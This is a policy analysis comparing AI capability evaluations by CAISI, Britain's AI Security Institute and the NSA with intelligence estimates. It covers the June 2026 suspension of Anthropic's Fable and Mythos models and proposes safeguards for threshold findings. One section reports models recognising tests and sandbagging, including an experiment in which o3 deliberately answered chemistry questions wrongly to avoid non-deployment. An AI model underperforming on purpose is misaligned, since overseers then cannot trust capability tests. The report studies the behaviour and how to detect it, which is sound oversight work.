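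On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The two stories may describe the same arrangement. They rest on different sources, which makes it fairly likely that the White House was taking a more direct role, but no published order shows who can instruct CAISI's staff.

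Informality makes any pressure harder to trace. When a secretary formally overrules an evaluator, a document usually records who did it. A White House aide who asks a tester to reconsider a phrase may leave no record, and the tester may not know whether the aide has the authority to ask.

Some people who welcome the change told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Gates made much the same argument about the CIA, and CAISI's recent history gives it some support. CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration suspended two Anthropic models in June, and Transformer concludes that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome.

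Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) similarly argues that cuts to agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests weaken trust in its oversight of AI. Kent had the same worry about analysts who work directly for policy officials.

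Gates believed that Congress deterred slanting by reading the CIA's reports, but that safeguard is much weaker for CAISI. Budd and Khanna had to rely largely on newspapers to learn what was happening there. If CAISI's staff work more closely with the White House while their reports stay secret, the White House will gain influence over them, and Congress will be less likely to notice if the White House misuses that influence.

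### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also began in 2023. Like CAISI, it works for a minister and has no direct power to regulate companies, but it seems to have much more influence.

Money explains some of the difference, since a larger staff can run more tests and more thorough ones. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because CAISI may have reported problems privately, and the ChatGPT Agent case shows that CAISI can find serious ones.

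AISI has also been freer to publish than CAISI. In December 2025 it released a *Frontier AI Trends Report* based on two years of tests of more than 30 models. AISI must also keep some results confidential to protect companies and the public, and the Kimi K3 assessment carried CAISI's name. But CAISI's researchers had to stop issuing their own reports because White House officials told them to.

The British institute is close to politicians. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. The institute also works with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. British officials already have the closeness that CAISI's White House supporters want, and the institute has several times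 CAISI's funding.

This arrangement carries the risk Kent described. Someone who advises the prime minister on AI policy and helps run the body that tests AI models may find it awkward to publish a result that undermines that advice. But the British government has less at stake in most findings, because nearly all the leading companies are American or Chinese. A finding about Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be a better test of AISI's independence than one about OpenAI or Anthropic.

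### Altered findings

Everything documented about CAISI in 2026 concerns control over the organisation. Officials changed its director, stopped its reports and sought a more direct say over its staff. The evidence ranges from official statements (on Burns and Fall) to anonymous sources (on the reporting lines). None of it shows that an official changed what testers had written about a model.

The Associated Press reported a fear that this could happen but no example of it. Khanna's list of complaints does not include an altered finding, though he had every reason to mention one if he knew of it. Two people familiar with CAISI's current role told Transformer that it was testing models and doing research as it always had.

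This is only mildly reassuring. In 2021 Zulauf could compare officials' public statements with the analysts' written work because he had access to both. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for CAISI's unpublished reports. They would also miss subtler pressure, such as a cancelled test or a tester who wrote "may have reached" after thinking about what had happened to Burns. To find out whether anyone has altered a finding since June, an investigator would need the test logs, successive drafts and final reports, and would have to interview staff who could speak without risking their jobs.

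## The June 2026 order suspending two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the executive order on voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. This is the clearest case so far of the US government halting a domestic developer's model because of a judgment about its danger, and the government did not publish that judgment.

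### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a way round Fable's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the report on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or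 the next morning.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The government cited a national security threat but gave no details, according to the source. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

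On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of trusted partners, but Fable remained unavailable. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, in an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

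### The evidence and the people who acted on it

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026) says that in the weeks before Fable's launch, the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack the model's safeguards. It says they spent thousands of hours in total and found no single method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. The statement does not name the American testers. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI had tested both the original and the improved safeguards, so CAISI probably did at least some of the early work, but no results are public.

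A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government did not object. CEPA, a Washington think tank, goes too far in describing the model as "reviewed and cleared" before launch, because under a voluntary system no official had the job of clearing it.

Lutnick's letter did not explain what the danger was. Anthropic says the government gave it only "verbal evidence" of one narrow bypass, and that the company then reviewed a report it believed had prompted the order. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official later said the government had run its own tests once it became apparent that the issue needed attention. The official's account does not make clear whether those tests came before or after the letter.

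At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that assessment was a job for CAISI. His answer doesn't establish whether CAISI had assessed this bypass before Lutnick acted. It would have had about a day to do so.

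Officials may also have been worried about Chinese access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used the model. Anthropic says officials never raised this when discussing the bypass and the controls. The suspicion would explain a ban on foreigners better than the bypass does, since an American criminal could exploit a bypass just as easily. Officials had also considered export controls some weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. They held off when Anthropic revoked that access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

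The official who spoke to Axios said Lutnick acted at Trump's direction. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also took part in the calls with Anthropic. Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for a letter of this kind. No agency therefore had the formal opportunity to disagree that the Energy Department had in 2002, when it recorded its doubts about the aluminium tubes in the Iraq estimate.

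### CAISI's part in the repair

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with changes it thought would resolve the problem. CAISI and the NSA told the company that the changes weren't good enough, according to the official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic made more changes, and agency heads gradually approved them. There is no public sign that CAISI took part in the original decision, so it evidently mattered more in these talks.

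The main repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its own reports, so the public has only Anthropic's paraphrase, which doesn't make clear whether "they" includes the original safeguards. CAISI's opinion weakens the case for the order only if it does.

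By then, Anthropic also had reason to sound agreeable. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale. It promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work with the evaluators, and computing power for testing and research. A company in that position is unlikely to press officials to publish the evidence against it.

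### The case for speed and the objection to the standard

The security case starts from Anthropic's own warnings that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, which made a way around those safeguards potentially serious. The public was already using Fable, so waiting for a full report would have left people exposed, whereas the government could reverse a mistaken shutdown. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed controls when he refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks claimed the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

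Anthropic replied that several less capable models it had tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results as those in Amazon's report. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

Both sides thought the underlying model was dangerous, so the dispute was about whether its safeguards still worked. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon had not obtained anything new, but weaker evidence that nobody could get more out of the technique, which only more testing could establish. A short precautionary pause was therefore defensible if officials admitted they did not yet know how serious the problem was. It is harder to justify keeping Fable offline for more than two weeks without publishing even a summary of the test results.

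Anthropic objected mainly to the standard the government had applied. It argued that every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and that recalling a model because of one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every company. The industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The proposed scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. On Anthropic's test results, Amazon's discovery would score low on how much it adds to existing tools. Developers have an obvious interest in a lenient scale, but even with a lenient one, Anthropic and the government would have been arguing about the same thing.

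Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to stop a release. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In its 12 June statement, the company said any power to block a model should rest on a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

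Five Democratic senators made a similar argument in a letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that officials might have been responding to real security concerns, but asked how the administration would tell an isolated bypass from an unacceptable capability, whether it would treat developers with comparable models alike, and how a company could rebut the evidence or appeal. They wanted Congress to write the process into law, partly because they feared that customers who could not rely on American models would turn to Chinese ones. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, also criticized the government's handling of the episode, saying it showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as quoted by Johnson in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

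### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Its rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

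Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with the order. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreign nationals from everywhere and did not identify any such use. He also treated access to a model as a release of its technology, although people who use Fable send requests and receive answers without ever obtaining the model itself. The department has treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

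The government could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, or that some answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, considered the government's legal authority at least plausible. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

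No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had lost access, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

The choice of law also affected what officials had to write down. Export controls concern who might obtain a technology, so when Lutnick eased and then lifted the restrictions, he referred to "diversion risks", the danger of the models reaching the wrong hands. He never had to state what capability level Fable had reached or how badly its safeguards had failed.

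### The handling of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to start the release with a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

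| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How they did it | A letter threatening criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| Who had access at first | Nobody outside Anthropic | About 20 companies |
| Who tested during the restriction | CAISI and the NSA | CAISI |
| General release | 1 July, for Fable | 9 July |

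The comparison gives some support to the administration's claim that it was worried about capability, because officials who cared only about punishing Anthropic had no reason to delay its main rival. An official had told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6's strongest version below its own Critical threshold, but reported that this version was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on a test of hacking ability.

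OpenAI still had a much easier time, partly because it had shown officials the model for a month and did not have to withdraw anything from the public. It had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process, which makes the process less voluntary than the executive order suggests.

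The White House was also inconsistent about whether it was approving models. According to Johnson, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable. A week later, when news broke that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

### A decision without a published finding

When OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, outsiders could follow the evidence, the judgment and the decision. In Fable's case, they can see the decision and some of the evidence, but not the judgment that connects them. Nobody outside the government knows who concluded that the bypass made Fable too dangerous, what threshold they used, or how confident they were.

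That leaves at least two explanations. Officials may have made an honest, perhaps hasty, technical judgment. GPT-5.6's treatment fits this explanation, and so does the end of the controls once Anthropic had made repairs. Alternatively, the quarrel between Anthropic and the administration may have driven the decision. Officials left other models online even though, according to Anthropic's tests, those models could produce the same results. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, but Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

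Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme hawkishness about national security (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Both could be true, because officials who already distrust a company will find a warning about it easier to believe. The public record can't settle the matter because, as Tech Policy Press observes, nearly all of it is second-hand and much of it comes from people with a stake in the outcome.

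None of this shows that anyone falsified a finding. An investigator can expose a falsified finding by checking it against the drafts and test logs, but with Fable there may have been no finding to check. Officials who receive an alarming report on Thursday can honestly act on Friday, before anyone has written a proper assessment. But without a finding, they have made no technical claim that anyone can check, which protects them if their motive was political and leaves them no good way to prove that it was sound.

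Even one page written that Friday, marked preliminary and low confidence, would have helped. It could have recorded who had tested the bypass and when, what they obtained with it, whether other public models did as well on the same test, and whether CAISI and the NSA agreed. Officials could have published this without revealing how the bypass worked. If the testers had reached abilities unique to Mythos, Anthropic's objection would have looked weak. If they had only repeated Amazon's results, or had not tested anything yet, the government would have had to defend the order as a precaution.

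A written finding would have answered much of what two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick in a letter on 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked what technical evaluations the order was based on, who had prepared them, and whether the department had held other models to the same standard. The finding would not have shown why Trump and Lutnick acted, since officials can use a sound finding as a pretext. It also would not have settled whether the order was lawful or whether the danger justified a worldwide shutdown.

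## Where AI capability findings differ from intelligence estimates

AI evaluators, like intelligence analysts, judge incomplete evidence for officials who may want a particular answer. But an evaluator can usually run the model and see what it does, whereas American analysts in 2002 could not get into Iraq to look for weapons. The evaluator often needs the cooperation of the company that built the model, however, and that company may have lobbyists in Washington and government contracts.

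### Results that others can check

The evaluator's biggest advantage over the intelligence analyst is that someone else can repeat the test. Analysts in Washington could not check Curveball's story themselves because they could not question him. If officials pressed an evaluator to clear a dangerous model, a second evaluator could run the same model on the same tasks and expose the false result. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, recommends running each test several times under reproducible conditions because AI systems perform inconsistently.

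A second evaluator needs access to the model and ideally to the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators have good reason to keep some test questions private. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, so an outsider who got a different result might not know whether the NSA had misjudged the model or used harder questions. Britain's AI Security Institute would be a natural second evaluator, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the White House's unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

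Evaluators can also set their criteria before they know the result, which intelligence analysts can rarely do so precisely. In Irregular's method, testers group tasks by difficulty, measure how often the model succeeds at each level, and find the difficulty at which success falls to a cut-off chosen in advance, such as 10%. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks, 40% of medium ones and 12% of hard ones. With a 10% cut-off it counts as able to do hard tasks, but with a 50% cut-off it counts as able to do only easy ones. Someone who chose the cut-off after seeing these figures could reach either finding while reporting every figure accurately.

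The cut-off should reflect how many attempts an attacker could make. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, 50 attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Outsiders cannot judge whether the US government's cut-offs are sensible, because they are secret.

Fixed criteria also need to specify the test conditions. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* describes a "rabbit-duck problem", named after the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. When testers report that a model did something dangerous under certain conditions, worried readers focus on the danger and sceptics on the conditions. Unless the criteria specify in advance whether a result counts when experts helped or when testers had removed the safeguards, each side will interpret the finding its own way.

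Later events can check some findings too. If an evaluator wrongly clears a model, its users may soon discover what it can do. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold is harder to check this way, because it may lead to a pause or to safeguards that prevent the feared attack. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. If they all did, nobody will soon learn whether they were right. Events are therefore less likely to expose an official who gets a safe model declared dangerous than one who gets a dangerous model cleared, so independent retesting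 is especially important for findings that stop a model.

### Access through the developer

Capability findings are harder to protect when the developer controls the evidence. Outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but raises the question of how to ensure that the results are useful.

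The government apparently learned about the encryption work because the companies disclosed it. A company that expected to be punished for such a disclosure might not make one the next time. An evaluator therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with developers even if no official is pressuring it.

The NSA is in a stronger position than CAISI, but it also depends on the companies. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, though this helps most with models that are already public. For unreleased models, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Disputes with the government can also interrupt access. According to DiMolfetta, parts of the NSA temporarily lost the use of Mythos 5 during the export control dispute with Anthropic.

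An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to examine a model is more like a weapons inspector than an intelligence analyst, and may be tempted to treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had no stockpiles of banned weapons. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, a forum post whose writer disclaims expertise, suggests that Iraq wanted to keep its regional enemies guessing and saw the inspections as a violation of its sovereignty. Similarly, a developer that refuses access may be protecting trade secrets. The refusal should lower an evaluator's confidence in a finding that clears the model, but it is weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

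### A domestic company as the subject

An American AI company that dislikes a capability finding can lobby, sue and withhold its technology, while a foreign government that dislikes an American intelligence estimate can usually do little about it in Washington. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argues that the delay and softening of Order 14409 reinforced a common view that leading technology executives have "astonishing sway" over the executive branch.

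Investors and government customers also have a stake in findings. Anthropic disclosed a confidential filing for a stock market listing on the day Trump signed the order, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). A finding about such a company could move its share price, so people have a financial reason to delay or soften the finding. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum three days after the order directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Officials who received a finding could therefore lose a tool if that finding stopped a model.

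Companies do not always want a low rating, however. Leicht argues that alarming results can help a developer, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking also looks impressive. He thinks developers can encourage such results by choosing what access to give evaluators and which findings to publicise.

A company's ability to defend itself offers some protection against a politicized finding that its model is dangerous. Few people in Washington believed Iraq's denials in 2002, but Anthropic could compare Fable with other companies' models and show Amazon's report to an outside expert. No one is as likely to contest a finding that wrongly clears a model. The company will not complain, and the people the model endangers probably won't know about the error. Rival companies might know, but they have little reason to invite stricter testing of their own models by objecting.

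### Automatic action and short-lived findings

An intelligence estimate does not oblige anyone to act, and Gates thought officials usually ignored analysis they disliked. A finding that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold may automatically trigger a pause or stricter safeguards. An official who opposes that action then has to change the finding or stop anyone from writing it. Evaluators should therefore expect more pressure when their findings trigger a more binding rule.

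A rule with no consequences causes a different problem. Leicht warns that if companies keep releasing models after alarming test results, people will get used to ignoring the results. Under Order 14409, a "covered" designation formally leads only to a voluntary review, but the practical consequences may be greater. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and likens the NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime". If the report is accurate, NSA testers may already be under more pressure than the text of the order suggests.

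Findings also go out of date quickly. A developer can update a model or give it better tools within months, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that as models improve, older benchmarks stop distinguishing between them, so testers have to replace those benchmarks. This makes it harder to tell whether a finding changed because of the model or the test. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue for evaluating models continually instead of relying on isolated tests. That would improve accuracy, but it would also give officials a respectable way to delay an unwelcome finding by asking for one more test of the newest version.

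Investigations of political pressure are too slow to help in such cases. The Pentagon's inspector general took well over a year to examine the complaints at Central Command. A developer could easily replace a model in that time.

### When a capability cannot be ruled out

Some developers take precautions when they cannot rule a capability out. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026 for a similar reason.

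The case for this rule is that test results give only a lower bound on a model's abilities. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), testers would have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses to show that nobody could misuse a model. Testers may have only a few weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. If a developer waits for proof that a model is dangerous, that proof might come from a real attack.

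Saying that testers "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability resembles the reasoning about Iraq, which had to prove that its weapons were gone. Nobody can prove that a model would fail at a dangerous task under every possible prompt, so the phrase could describe almost any advanced model. An official who disliked a company could always claim that the testers had not looked hard enough. Evaluators who had missed one dangerous capability might also become too suspicious. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* suggests that American agencies may have overcorrected in this way in 2002, because they had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War.

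The main reply is that the two possible errors differ in how much harm they do. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the capability, *M* the harm from failing to act if it does, and *A* the harm from acting if it doesn't. Acting is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, that is, when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *M*). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, but only about 2% if missing a real danger would do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm.

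Invading Iraq on a false alarm did enormous harm and couldn't be undone. Extra safeguards on Opus 4 did far less harm, and people could still use the model. But that difference doesn't justify every precaution. When the government forced Anthropic to take Fable offline, all its users lost access for more than two weeks, including those using it to find and fix security flaws. A false alarm also makes people less likely to believe the next warning. A 2% chance of a dangerous capability might justify closer monitoring but not a shutdown.

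In 2002, analysts judged whether Iraq had banned weapons by using a rule meant for deciding whether to lift sanctions. Evaluators can avoid much of this mistake by keeping their findings separate from the rules for acting on them. An evaluator who cannot rule out a capability should say that the model may have reached the threshold and give a probability. Officials can then take precautions without claiming that the model has reached it.

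The developer also needs a realistic way to satisfy the rule. The Frontier Model Forum describes starting with a comparison against an older, safe model and running more demanding tests only if the comparison is inconclusive. Testers can also use repeated failures to put an upper limit on a model's likely success rate. If the model fails all of 300 independent attempts at a task, they can be 95% confident that the rate under those conditions is below about 1%. Better prompts or tools could still raise the rate, and even 1% may be too high if an attacker can try thousands of times.

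### Models that may hide their abilities

That calculation assumes the model is not failing on purpose. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. A deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in testing and act differently after release. It could also deliberately underperform on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

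Experiments have produced evidence that AI models can recognize tests and can deliberately underperform on them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. That September, OpenAI described an experiment in which its o3 model read that it would not be deployed if it did too well on a chemistry test, and then deliberately answered some questions wrongly. The setting was artificial, so the result does not show how often models underperform in ordinary tests, but evaluators cannot dismiss the possibility.

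Iraq had hidden weapons before, so analysts could not dismiss the possibility that it was doing so again, but they went wrong by letting concealment explain away the missing evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that a model without it would always fail the test. If a capable model would fail 10% of the time, a failed test lowers the probability to about 2%. If a capable model would fail 50% of the time because it sometimes hides its ability, a failed test lowers the probability only to about 11%.

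Suspecting that a model failed a test on purpose makes the failure less reassuring, but the failure still lowers the probability that the model has the capability. It could raise that probability only if capable models were more likely to fail than incapable ones. An evaluator who becomes more worried because a model failed therefore needs other evidence of deception, such as written reasoning in which the model plans to fail.

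Evaluators can look for that evidence more directly than analysts could in the Iraq case. They can disguise a test as ordinary work, train a copy of the model on the task to see whether a hidden ability appears, or examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test. If several good checks find nothing, the suspicion should weaken. But some of these checks require access to the model's internals, which Apollo Research calls white-box access, and a developer may refuse it.

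Officials who have already made up their minds can also exploit the possibility that a model is concealing its capabilities. Those who want the model condemned can dismiss every low score as a trick, while those who want it cleared can call any suspicion far-fetched. ICD 203 has a useful rule that analysts should describe factors affecting a source's credibility, including "possible denial and deception", and it applies here because the model is one of the sources in a capability test.

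### Whether ICD 203 binds the NSA's tests

The NSA may already have to follow that rule. ODNI applies ICD 203 to the intelligence community as the National Security Act defines it, and the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) lists the NSA as a member. The list does not include CAISI or any other part of the Commerce Department. It also omits CISA, which is helping to develop the classified benchmarks.

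It is less clear whether the directive covers a benchmark result. ICD 203 applies its standards to each "analytic product" but doesn't define the term. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, defines a disseminated analytic product as an intelligence product that an agency's analytic component creates and that the agency reviews and sends to outside readers. A table of scores from the NSA's technical testers might not qualify, because the testers may not belong to an analytic component and the table may never leave the agency.

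It is also unclear whether test results for an American company's model count as intelligence. The U.S. Code defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations or people, or about international terrorism, and the model is none of these. But the Code's definition of intelligence only "includes" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, so it may cover other information. Its definition of national intelligence also extends to information gathered inside the United States about threats to the country. An NSA paper on what Chinese hackers could do with an American model would therefore easily count as intelligence, but a bare statement that the model had crossed a threshold would fit the definition less well.

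Order 14409 calls for a "determination" by the NSA's director, but ICD 203 governs analysis, not officials' decisions. The directive most plausibly covers a written NSA assessment that interprets the tests for other agencies, but not the raw scores or the director's designation of a model. If so, the designation, which is the judgment that matters most to a developer, would not be covered even if the NSA followed the directive faithfully.

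Other rules don't clearly fill the gap. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* refers questions of analytic bias back to ICD 203. A provision on testing standards for the intelligence agencies' AI models also forbids officers to make vendors alter models to favour particular viewpoints, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary. This would protect models from political interference, but not findings about them. A developer cannot use Order 14409 to challenge a designation in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights, according to its Federal Register text. The order also doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*.

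Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, could amend ICD 203 to explicitly cover the NSA's model assessments. He and the Commerce Secretary could also designate CAISI as part of the intelligence community, which would bring it under ICD 203 but probably make its work more secret and less credible abroad. But Clayton also holds the White House's AI portfolio, so he would be deciding how much to protect findings that could obstruct his own policy.

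## How a threshold finding could be written and protected

ICD 203 leaves AI capability findings largely unprotected, so an evaluator needs its own procedure. It can take most of the rules from the intelligence agencies and add new ones where theirs failed. The rules have to withstand pressure from officials who want a model cleared or condemned. They work mainly by making interference visible, because no written procedure can stop a president who is willing to fire everyone who follows it.

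### Before testing begins

The evaluator first writes a plan that identifies the question and the exact version of the model, and fixes the threshold, the tasks, the amount of elicitation and the calculation that will turn scores into a finding. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for licensed private evaluators, who would record the plan before testing, justify any later change, and report planned tests separately from exploratory findings. Testers should still explore, since they may find a danger nobody planned for, but readers should know that no threshold was set for it in advance.

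The plan may have to stay secret to protect the test questions. The evaluator can still publish a hash of the plan, a short code computed from the file, before testing starts. Anyone who later sees the plan can recompute the code, and if the two codes don't match, someone has changed the plan.

Officials should give their input at this stage. They can ask for tests of the attacks that worry them most, and they should announce what they will do at each level of probability. Kent and Gates both wanted policymakers to guide analysts, and guidance is much safer before there is a result to argue about.

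### What the finding contains

The finding answers the question in the plan and leaves the decision to officials. Kalkar and colleagues call this "evidence, not verdicts". An evaluator who also recommends a pause gives opponents of the pause a reason to attack the tests. Under ICD 203, analysts should still address the implications of what they report, and an evaluator can do that by describing what an attacker could achieve with the model.

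A threshold finding could state the likelihood first, using a term from the ICD 203 scale with the evaluator's own number beside it. A separate sentence could then give the confidence level and the reasons for it. The intelligence agencies never agreed on what "moderate confidence" meant, so the reasons matter more than the label. They should cover how much time and access the testers had, which assumptions the finding depends on, and what new evidence would change it.

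ODNI strongly encourages analysts to summarise how good their sources are overall and which ones matter most. In a threshold finding, this summary would rank the evidence by who produced it. Tests that the evaluator designed and ran deserve the most weight. A developer's own results come next, provided the evaluator has the full logs and can repeat some of the runs, and a developer's unsupported statements come last. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that an evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Reports from rivals and investors need the same grading, as Amazon's report on Fable did.

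Sometimes the honest result is "insufficient evidence", which means the testers cannot give a useful probability, as they would with "may have reached". Kalkar and colleagues want it to count as a valid outcome so that a developer cannot get a pass by withholding information. But an official could use it to avoid an unwelcome answer, so the finding should state what was missing and who failed to provide it.

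Any tester or participating agency can add a dissent. The secret, congressional and public versions must all keep the dissents and the finding's stated likelihood and confidence, even if the evaluator removes technical details that would help an attacker. The public version should name any agency that dissents, which the 2002 white paper on Iraq did not do. Individual testers should be able to stay anonymous.

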